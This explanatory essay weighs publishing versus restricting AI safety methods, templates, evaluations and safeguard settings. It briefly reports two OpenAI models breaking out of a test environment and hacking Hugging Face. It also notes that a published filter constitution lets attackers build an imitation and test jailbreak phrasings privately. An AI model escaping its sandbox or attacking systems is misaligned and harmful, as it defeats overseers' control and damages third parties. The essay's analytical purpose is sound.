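# Publishing AI Safety Methods and Templates: Benefits, Risks and Evidence That Sharing Improves Safety

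## What is published, and in what form

AI safety methods are procedures for finding or reducing unacceptable risk in an AI system, or for showing that no such risk exists. The companies, universities and government institutes that develop these methods often publish them as guidance documents, fill-in forms, software or lists of rules that a competitor, a regulator or a student can use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers in some cases to share information about the risks of general-purpose AI. Beyond that, each organisation decides what to release, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how much that should be.

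### Safety cases and templates

Much of the disagreement concerns safety cases, which are older than modern AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear power, aviation and the railways all use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. In energy and petrochemicals, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules, and critics objected that a firm could follow them without closely examining how its own plant might fail. Under a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

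Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence behind the argument, and the scope within which the case applies. They sketch one for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope is a deployment in which anyone with a free online account can use the model and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results and a report from outside specialists who probed the model for dangerous behaviour. The sketch is an illustration, and they do not say that such a case would be sound.

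Writing such an argument from scratch takes a lot of work, much of which would be the same from one system to the next. Templates reduce this repetition. A template is a reusable document or argument with blanks, and instantiating it means filling the blanks with the facts and evidence of a particular system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, show both the template and the instantiated argument for a machine-learning (ML) component that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. Curly braces mark the blanks.

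| Part of the argument | Template | Filled in for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | {ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment | The object detection component satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment |
| Context: the system | {description of system and system architecture} | System and architecture report 2.04 |
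| Context: the requirements | {system safety requirements allocated to ML component} | Find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames once it is within 80 metres; report a sign that is not there in under 1% of frames; place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Assumption | Earlier safety work on the whole system identified the right requirements | The same: the template has no blank here |

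Filling in the claim takes a few seconds, but the requirements take more work. For a figure like 95%, the engineers have to decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles they would tolerate (one possible yardstick is a careful and competent human driver), then work out how many signs a car meets in that distance and how many frames the camera delivers per sign. The 80 metres depends on the car's top speed and on its brakes in bad weather. The template has blanks for these numbers but doesn't supply them. The assumption in the last row is easy to overlook because every user of the template inherits it without typing anything. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced this template, leaves the argument for that assumption to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

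Safety engineers often call a template an "argument pattern". *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "pattern" only for a fragment of reasoning that can recur in many safety cases, and "template" for the blueprint of a complete one. The paper also explains why AI needs its own templates. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification and can freeze it once they have certified it, but developers discover many of a large AI model's abilities after training. A firm that builds its product on someone else's model may also get no notice when that model changes. A filled-in template can therefore go out of date even if its owner changes nothing.

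A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harmful use of a model, such as a filter on requests.

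Judging by *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, a typical framework names levels of dangerous capability and commits the company to evaluations that show whether a model is getting close to them. It also sets out the safeguards and security that must then be in place, and the conditions for halting development. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers a single system. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case has to show that the company kept to its framework and explain why doing so makes the system safe, which a framework can easily leave unsaid.

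### Six things an organisation can release

"Publishing a safety method" can mean releasing a method, a blank template, a completed safety case, test software, test content, or the exact settings of a safeguard. These differ a good deal in how much they reveal about any real system.

A method in the narrow sense is a description of work to do. AMLAS, for example, gives developers six stages to follow, from setting the scope of the safety argument to checking the component in the finished product.

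*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a blank template, not tied to any particular model, that a developer could use to argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer breaks that claim down by listing the easiest ways the model could do harm, such as helping a technically minded amateur match an apprentice security specialist at finding flaws in critical infrastructure. For each one, the developer picks test tasks that stand in for the real activity, runs the model on them, and reports whether it scored above the apprentice's level. Every step depends on a further claim that somebody could dispute, such as the claim that the tasks resemble real hacking, and the template marks places for those objections too. The top-level claim is "no unacceptable cyber risk", with no probability attached, because Goemans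 and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably measure a frontier model against a numerical threshold.

A completed safety case contains details about a specific system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator, so publishing those details was unlikely to endanger anyone. More is at stake when a company publishes a case about its own frontier model, and its reasons can be hard for outsiders to determine. Google DeepMind released a case arguing that its models lack the ability to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue their own goals. Outside reviewers began by guessing the case's purpose, since that might affect how they should review it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists more than a dozen possible purposes, including supporting a deployment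 decision, building a template for later cases, and heading off regulation.

Test software runs an evaluation and records the result, while test content is the questions, tasks and scenarios given to the model. An organisation can publish either without the other. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, which is test software, in May 2024. A companion collection of test content, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Petri, from the AI company Anthropic, is software in which one AI model questions another and looks for misbehaviour. Its first trial, on 14 models, used 111 written instructions as test content to start the conversations.

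The last category of published material is the exact settings of a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters whose developers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should permit and restrict, and then generate training examples from it. That list counts as a setting, as do the rules in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). OpenAI released those rules as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that sorts text according to whatever written policy its user supplies. Of all the published material, settings bring the reader closest to a working defence. Publishing them lets a small company copy a good filter, but it also reveals what the filter allows and blocks.

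### Degrees of openness

"Open" can mean several things, the weakest being that anyone may read a document. The 2021 AMLAS guidance is free to download, and its Creative Commons licence lets anyone share it, but distributing an altered version requires permission. The 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues describes the same method under a licence without that restriction. A firm that wanted to publish its own revised AMLAS would be better off starting from the paper.

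An open licence also lets people reuse and change the material. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a company safety framework with model wording and placeholders, is in the public domain, so a developer can paste it into its own policy without crediting METR. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that Inspect is under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. SMIRK's code is under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. A licence does not solve practical problems such as storage. Borg and colleagues had 185 gigabytes of images to share and no project partner willing to store them for the long term, until a Swedish nonprofit agreed to.

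Outsiders may be free to change their own copy of a tool without being able to contribute to the original. Inspect has had more than 240 contributors, but Inspect Evals recently restricted who can contribute code. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November 2026, accepts code only from contributors the maintainers have already approved. Everyone else can report a fault and upload test logs that demonstrate it. The collection is still as free to use as before.

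Who controls that version also matters, because competitors have reason to doubt the neutrality of a test that one AI company owns. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. A project can have independent governance and still turn contributions away, and a company can keep full control of a tool while giving the code to anyone who asks, so these arrangements are not levels that each include the ones below.

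### Why this differs from releasing model weights

A more prominent debate about openness in AI concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take a model offline after releasing its weights, because others can copy and share them, and that a safety case for such a model may therefore need more foresight.

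Nobody can recall published weights or a published safety method, but the two give recipients different things. Weights provide the model's abilities, including any dangerous ones, while a safety method provides knowledge of how somebody tests or guards a system. An attacker benefits from that knowledge only as long as a real system depends on what was disclosed. A developer whose filter follows a written constitution can publish it and still rewrite it when new threats appear. However, new wording will not help much if the published text exposes a weakness that all filters of that type share.

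A safety tool can also be a model with openly released weights, as gpt-oss-safeguard is. ROOST, the open-source safety organisation that announced it with OpenAI, described it as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn". The arguments about releasing weights apply fully to gpt-oss-safeguard, but much less to OpenAI's rules for teenagers, because those are text.

### Three views and three questions of fact

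One view is that researchers should publish safety methods by default. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) presents one of the strongest versions of this view, calling for "extreme transparency." Researchers would register test plans in advance and release data and evaluation pipelines at the outset, so that outsiders could find errors in time to correct them. They would also release checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), which goes well beyond publishing methods.

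Another view is that some or all of the detail should stay restricted. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, withholds working attack prompts and held-out test material from the public but gives authorised auditors access to them. This is a form of tiered disclosure, in which an organisation publishes some parts of a method, shares others only with vetted parties and may keep the rest private.

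The third view is doubt about safety cases themselves. Critics have long said that they give a false sense of assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and review. If the critics are right, publishing more templates will mainly produce more paperwork. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do.

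Some of this disagreement is a difference in temperament, but most of it depends on three factual questions. The first is whether disclosure helps people who attack AI systems more than people who defend them. Anyone who thinks it does will want restriction, however popular the published methods become. The second is whether other organisations adopt and improve what is published. If they do not, openness will not deliver the main benefit its advocates promise. The third is whether adoption leads to fewer failures, injuries or cases of misuse, or only changes organisations' documents. Few organisations collect the data needed to answer this. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the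 world.

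## The case for publishing by default

People who want safety methods published by default give five main reasons. These have different premises, so one can be wrong without undermining the others.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | Copying a method costs almost nothing, and one firm's use of it takes nothing from another's | Every extra user is a gain, so the method should be free to all |
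| Error-finding | Authors miss some of their own mistakes; outsiders can catch them only if they can see the method | Published methods become more reliable than secret ones |
| Starting point | Many developers can't afford safety specialists; adapting a finished method takes less skill than inventing one | Publication helps the weakest developers most |
| Comparability | Regulators and buyers can compare two systems only if somebody has measured both in the same way | Developers should share common methods and report results in a common form |
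| Rivalry | Everyone suffers if anyone loses control of a powerful AI system; methods for preventing this give their owner little advantage | Even rival companies and states should share them |

### The Columbia Convening

Most of these arguments appear in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part, including some from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. The proceedings report that developers were duplicating one another's safety tools and that the tools often did not work together. This affects developers who build on open models most, because companies that sell access to closed models usually include some filtering.

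The waste is the heart of the public-good argument. Large companies mostly build their safety systems in isolation and solve the same problems separately, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, while small platforms can afford neither commercial products nor engineers of their own. When ROOST launched, the team at the social network Bluesky said that matching the protections of established companies takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars". If ten firms each write the same filter, they have paid for it ten times. (Ten separately written filters would at least fail in different places, which is a real cost of everyone copying one.)

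Advocates argue that publishing helps people find errors, and they point to the history of open-source software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) attributes that software's success to anyone being able to inspect it and fix its flaws. Publication has also exposed flaws in AI safety tools. The OECD keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and François and colleagues cite a World Privacy Forum analysis that found many of the tools use faulty or discredited measures of qualities such as fairness. Outsiders could check the tools because the catalogue was public, but anyone who looked there could also have picked up the faulty measures. Publication therefore spreads mistakes as well as exposing them, and the argument depends on somebody checking what is published.

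Closed filters are harder to check than open ones. François and colleagues note that some commercial services return a verdict without the probability behind it, and outsiders need those probabilities to compute some standard measures of accuracy. Open models also let outsiders run further tests. ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes a project from a December 2025 hackathon that tested gpt-oss-safeguard for built-in preferences by giving it controversial statements and no policy to judge them by.

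To make content filters easier to compare, the convening produced a reporting template and tried it on about 20 of them. The template has headings for the harms and languages a filter covers, its size, the form of its output, and whether it explains its decisions. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, covers 13 categories of harm and eight languages, while Google's ShieldGemma covers four categories in English only. A buyer can see that the two are not substitutes, but not which one catches more harmful text, because the template only links to published accuracy results, and Llama Guard's come from its developer. François and colleagues also complain that there are too many overlapping benchmarks. Publication alone can therefore make comparison harder, because comparing filters requires people to agree on the same test.

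The participants in the convening concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and set aside attacks by motivated, experienced adversaries. The proceedings address the worry that open tools would help attackers by quoting the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reported a general consensus among security specialists that open-sourcing security tools does more good than harm. The convening makes a good case for sharing a filter against bullying, but a much less complete one for sharing defences against a capable attacker.

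### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, launched a coalition to build open security tools for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes a choice between defences inside "a few opaque systems" and defences that anyone can study and adapt. NVIDIA contributed NOOA, a research framework meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace.

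The alliance's favourite example is an attack that same month, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed AI tools blocked the defenders' forensic work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights. It supports publishing safety methods only indirectly, because Hugging Face might have kept using the closed tools if it had been able to read and edit the rules that blocked it.

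The members have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and the Linux Foundation lists more competition in chips, applications and services among the benefits of open weights. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The launch statement also urges policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reports that John Strand, who owns a security firm, sees many initiatives of this kind as attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, were absent from the launch, and they have commercial interests too. The members' interests don't refute the arguments for openness, but they do make a long list of members weak evidence that openness makes AI safer, since many of them would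 gain from openness whether or not it does.

The alliance wants some information kept private. In August its members proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, to which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a plan to publish reusable tests, detection rules and policies based on the exchange's findings. This form of tiered disclosure is probably sensible, because few companies would report an embarrassing near miss if the report would be public.

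### Sharing with rivals

The rivalry argument concludes that a government should give safety methods even to its adversaries. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where the United States invents a better way to detect deceptive output from an AI system. If the US classifies the method, it becomes a little safer, but its adversaries keep using worse methods and are as likely as before to lose control of a system. If the US publishes the method, its adversaries can become safer too. The US keeps its lead, because a method for detecting deception does not help anyone train a more powerful model.

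The argument depends heavily on that last premise, and the essay raises a counterexample. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model both better behaved and more useful. The essay responds that safety methods differ in how much capability they add. It argues that evaluations, monitoring systems and tools for examining a model's internal workings add little, so states should publish them in full. For methods that improve both safety and capability, a state could remove the details that would help a rival build stronger models, and where it can't, it should accept a small loss.

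This reply is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the essay's conclusion that publishing "costs nothing strategically". The more modest claim, that the strategic disadvantage is small compared with the danger everyone shares, is easier to defend and would be enough to justify releasing most evaluations.

Publishing a method also does not ensure that a rival will use it. The essay concedes that state agencies would not disclose their methods voluntarily, and proposes legal mandates at home and international inspections modelled on those for nuclear material. Inspectors could in principle check that states were using the methods as well as disclosing them. Without some check of this kind, the US in the example would make its adversaries' systems safer only if they were already looking for help.

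The essay's second aim is to prevent AI-enabled dictatorship, which complicates the case for publishing. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but according to the essay, AI could remove that constraint. A technique that keeps an AI system reliably under its owner's control would be very useful to such a regime. Publishing it could make a state less likely to lose control of its AI but more likely to use AI to control its citizens.

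### A worked case: OpenAI's rules for teenagers

Publishing by default can give small developers safety rules to use in their own products. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, released in March 2026, contains six policies, on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Each policy includes labels and examples, and works with gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. After the model labels a piece of text, the developer decides how to handle it, such as by blocking it or sending it to a human reviewer.

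Every policy also comes with test examples, so a developer who changes the wording can rerun them to measure whether the filter has got better or worse. The examples are less useful to a developer who extends a policy to a new kind of risk, because that requires new examples.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, and everyone.ai, an organisation that studies children's use of AI, advised OpenAI on which content its teen safety policies should cover, how to structure the prompts and how to treat borderline cases. According to OpenAI, even experienced teams struggle to turn a general goal like protecting teenagers into precise rules, and end up with gaps or with filters that block too much. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the policies help to set "a meaningful safety floor". OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they do not include everything it uses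 internally. The company had another reason to be seen helping, because families of young people who died after long interactions with ChatGPT were suing it (The Next Web, *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*).

The pack is a good example of how publishing gives developers a starting point, but a poor example of how it makes products easier to compare. OpenAI encourages every developer to adapt the policies, so two apps could both truthfully say they use the pack while enforcing quite different rules. A parent or regulator would learn little from that claim without seeing each app's edited version and its test results.

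There is little evidence that the pack is being used. The clearest sign is that everyone.ai has written a further policy, on chatbots that encourage exclusive relationships or too much reliance on them. Advocates hope for this kind of improvement, but everyone.ai had helped with the original. Techzine's *OpenAI launches tools to help develop safer apps* left open whether developers would widely adopt the pack.

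Osprey, a tool for investigating abuse on online platforms, has a much better record. Discord donated it to ROOST, and according to ROOST it now processes more than 50 million events a day at Bluesky and other organisations. Osprey is finished software that solves a daily problem for its users, which may explain much of the difference. However, the figure measures usage and doesn't show whether the tool has made anyone safer.

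### Who keeps shared methods current

A weakness of the public-good argument is that if everyone can copy a method for free, its author can't easily charge for it, so nobody earns anything by keeping it up to date. This is a bigger problem in AI because the systems change so quickly, and an abandoned safety tool can do more harm than a missing one if people still trust it. François and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping safety tools current among the main obstacles developers face. They also describe most of the training methods for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) as research artefacts rather than mature tools. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) says that part of ROOST's work in its first year was to revive "orphaned but critical projects".

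One reply is that foundations can collect money from the companies that depend on shared work. Seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million for open-source security in March 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). In June the founding members of Akrites, a project to fix vulnerabilities in critical open-source software, promised engineers as well as funding (Linux Foundation, 2026). Since direct competitors are paying for shared upkeep, the problem is not hopeless. But the money is for software that banks, hospitals and the AI companies themselves already rely on, and no such wealthy organisations yet depend on a safety case template or a set of rules for teenagers.

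A foundation can also reassure contributors who don't want their work to benefit a competitor. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026, about five weeks after its launch. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had found NVIDIA's control of the alliance "a little troubling" and expected the move to make other companies more willing to contribute. Anthropic's transfer of Petri to a nonprofit had a similar purpose.

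Public funding would suit methods that no company depends on. NVIDIA asks both governments and companies to invest in shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators. Britain's AI Security Institute already develops Inspect with public money.

After the convening, Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST, an example of the nonprofit steward, with $28 million. Its partners agreed to use its tools and contribute code in return, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*. The arrangement is clever because a company that uses a tool every day has its own reasons to fix it. It works less well for tools the partners don't need, and at the end of 2025 François wrote that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. ROOST has since released Coop 1.0, which includes child-safety functions, and in November 2026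 it launched independent research into how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. The error-finding argument depends on this kind of checking, which volunteers can't easily do because the law in many countries forbids them to possess the test material.

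## The case for restricting disclosure

Nobody proposes publishing the images used to test a child-safety filter. People who favour restriction think a milder form of the same caution should apply to much other safety work, including a filter's rules, the questions in a dangerous-capability test and sometimes the safety argument itself. Some of their reasons concern public safety, but others mainly serve the interests of the company that holds the information and deserve more suspicion.

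### What attackers and developers can do with a published method

If a company's filter follows a written constitution that an attacker has never seen, the attacker has to test requests on the live system, where every failed attempt may alert the company or get an account banned. An attacker who has the constitution can generate training examples from it, as the company did, and build an imitation of the filter. The attacker can then try thousands of phrasings in private and send the company only the few that worked.

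The problem also arises when nobody is malicious. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers public agencies that want language models to help assess grant applications. Applicants who know the scoring rubric can tailor their applications to it, which makes a high score a less reliable sign of a good project.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a lab can reverse a decision to hold something back but not a decision to publish. This is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a disclosure would be. But they accept that secrecy can shut out researchers who would have found a flaw in a filter, and customers go on relying on that filter in the meantime.

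A report can do harm even if it contains no instructions for misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that six large AI companies support, warns of "attention hazards", where a publication alerts people to a form of misuse they might not have considered. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore advises evaluators not to single out a model that is both good at producing harmful biological information and poorly guarded, since a would-be attacker would then know which model to choose.

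Published tests raise a concern about developers, whose models may have already seen the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has peeked at the exam. This can happen without cheating, because training data includes a great deal of text from the web, and published questions can end up in it by accident. Keeping a test off the web does not fully solve the problem, because an outside evaluator who sends questions to a company's model also sends them to the company. Evaluators have traditionally relied on contracts and the company's promises not to log the questions.

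Secret tests have a drawback, though, because everyone else has to trust whoever wrote them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* calls for consistent checks of powerful systems against public, interpretable benchmarks. Publishing the method and a few sample questions while withholding the rest gives up some outside scrutiny to keep the test informative for longer.

### Safety research that also improves models

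Some safety methods also help people build stronger models. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the technique in ChatGPT, whose success brought much more money and competition into the field. Critics conclude that the safety researchers who developed and published RLHF sped up a race they wanted to slow down. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, disagreed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that other techniques could achieve much of the same effect, and that avoiding RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer, with a more abrupt change when they found out.

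There is a similar dispute over interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Someone who understands why one design works has a better chance of inventing another. For instance, Anthropic's researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that look for an earlier occurrence of a pattern in a text and continue it the same way. In 2022 the designers of H3, a new type of language model, used a test of that ability to identify what existing alternatives to the standard design lacked.

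The case for publishing interpretability research is that it may be one of the few ways to catch a model that hides its aims, and that secrecy would hurt a small research community more than it would slow large companies, which have many other ways to improve their models. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan found no general answer. They recommended publishing work widely unless it has a high potential to increase AI capabilities, in which case researchers should first share it with a few trusted people.

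Wasil and colleagues argue that even if 90% of the groups building powerful AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to push ahead with a dangerous system. A published dual-use method reaches both kinds of group, and the careless ones can use the extra capability and skip the precautions. Secrecy would therefore widen the careful groups' lead, although Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the leading groups are the careful ones. Their paper concerns AI research in general. Applied to safety methods, the argument has some force for a training technique but almost none for a blank safety case template.

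### Lawyers and competitors

A published safety case records the risks a company considered, the ones it accepted and the assumptions it did not test. If someone is later harmed, a frank admission, such as that the company tested its filter only in English, could become evidence against it in court. A company that expects this has a reason to write more vaguely or to skip tests. Competitors can also learn from the document how a defence works and what a forthcoming model can do.

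These fears affect private exchanges too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. If telling a rival about a near miss also creates a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will tell their rivals less. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public.

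The legal worry is real, but it is little reason to think that secrecy makes anyone safer. A company with weak safeguards has even more to fear from lawyers than one with strong ones, so the quality of a company's safeguards cannot be inferred from its wish to withhold information. Legislators could also protect companies that report honestly, which would remove much of the reason for withholding.

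### Publishing in tiers

People who favour restriction usually support tiered disclosure, which means publishing the structure of a method, sharing test content and detailed results with vetted parties, and keeping the settings of safeguards private. In March 2025, the Forum developed a version of this for tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm. In the table, a threat model is an account of who might do harm, by what means and with what help.

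| Who may see it | What the Forum puts there | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, the general method, the models tested, a sample question without its hazardous details, the overall results and the study's limitations | The name of a model, if the results reveal a serious weakness that attackers could exploit |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and the techniques that testers used to get more out of the model | Full threat models for the most severe threats, which should stay mostly private |
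| Only those who need it to deal with the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets | A vulnerability, once the developer has fixed it or a set time has passed, such as 12 months |

The Forum is stricter than most about test content and mostly confines it to developers, evaluators and security agencies. The experts it consulted disagreed about whether to publish techniques for getting more out of a model. Many wanted to, with good reason, because a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard. The Forum's compromise is to publish a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent, and share the details privately.

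Some of the experts also argued for more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is right, the details give an attacker little, and outsiders need them to check it. When a model turns out to have the ability, a company might publish only an overall risk level. This makes sense case by case, but the public record will then contain full accounts of reassuring tests and very short accounts of alarming ones, so anyone who judged the field by its published evaluations would be too optimistic.

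An author who wants to publish is not the ideal judge of which tier a finding belongs in. Wasil and colleagues propose a review board drawn from a lab's safety and security teams, with a questionnaire about catastrophic risks to complete before each release. Findings that fail the review would go into a private, time-stamped repository. The board's members would work for the lab, so they would be better placed to notice a danger to the public than to stop the lab from hiding embarrassing findings.

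### The UK template for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute applied a similar division to safeguards in February 2025. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers, and an accompanying template turns them into a list of questions. The institute drew on its own safeguard tests, including those on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve. A usage policy might say that users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The developer rewrites this as a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so, and names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
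2. The developer lists its safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users from reaching the system at all, and some maintain the other defences over time. If details are commercially sensitive, the developer need not give all of them to every party.
3. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work, for example by hiring specialists to attack them. Third parties should either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
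4. The developer plans regular reassessments, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. The developer explains why the evidence and the plan together meet the requirements. Outside reviewers criticise this justification, and the developer may publish a redacted version.

Anyone can therefore read the questions, but only selected reviewers can read the full answers. Redaction is the weak point because, unless a law requires otherwise, the developer chooses what to remove, and the public cannot tell whether a missing paragraph would have helped attackers or embarrassed the company.

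Developers also choose their own requirements and much of their own evidence, so two honestly completed templates might be hard to compare. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It builds on the five steps to argue, for a hypothetical developer, that safeguards keep the risk below a specified level. This helps with a practical difficulty, since a company may know how its safeguards performed under attack but not what the results imply for a decision about release.

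*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, asks companies to make their safeguards easier to compare by reporting, in a standard form, how easily people can get past them, how the model performs when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Companies would report separately for each major way they offer a model, since its safeguards can differ between customers. This fits tiered disclosure well because a company can publish all these numbers without revealing its filter rules, though outsiders would still have to take the numbers on trust.

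### Sharing among the Frontier Model Forum's members

The Forum also runs a private channel for its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Before that, the Forum arranged briefings on work that members were publishing anyway, including Anthropic's research on jailbreaks, to share it responsibly with researchers at other firms.

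Under the agreement, a member first checks whether its finding belongs to one of three categories: flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak; threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The member then shares the finding confidentially, through a system the Forum designed to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak could generate training examples from it to fix the flaw in its own model, or add it to a private test.

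Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026). The Forum has also used these exchanges to write guidance and assemble test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate science or an attack. It says the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples or figures, so readers cannot judge how large the improvements are.

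The channel also has a commercial use. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. The safety argument for this is that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole told Congress. But US officials estimated, according to the newspaper's source, that copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. The same exchange protects both the public and the members' revenue, and an outsider cannot tell how much of it serves each purpose.

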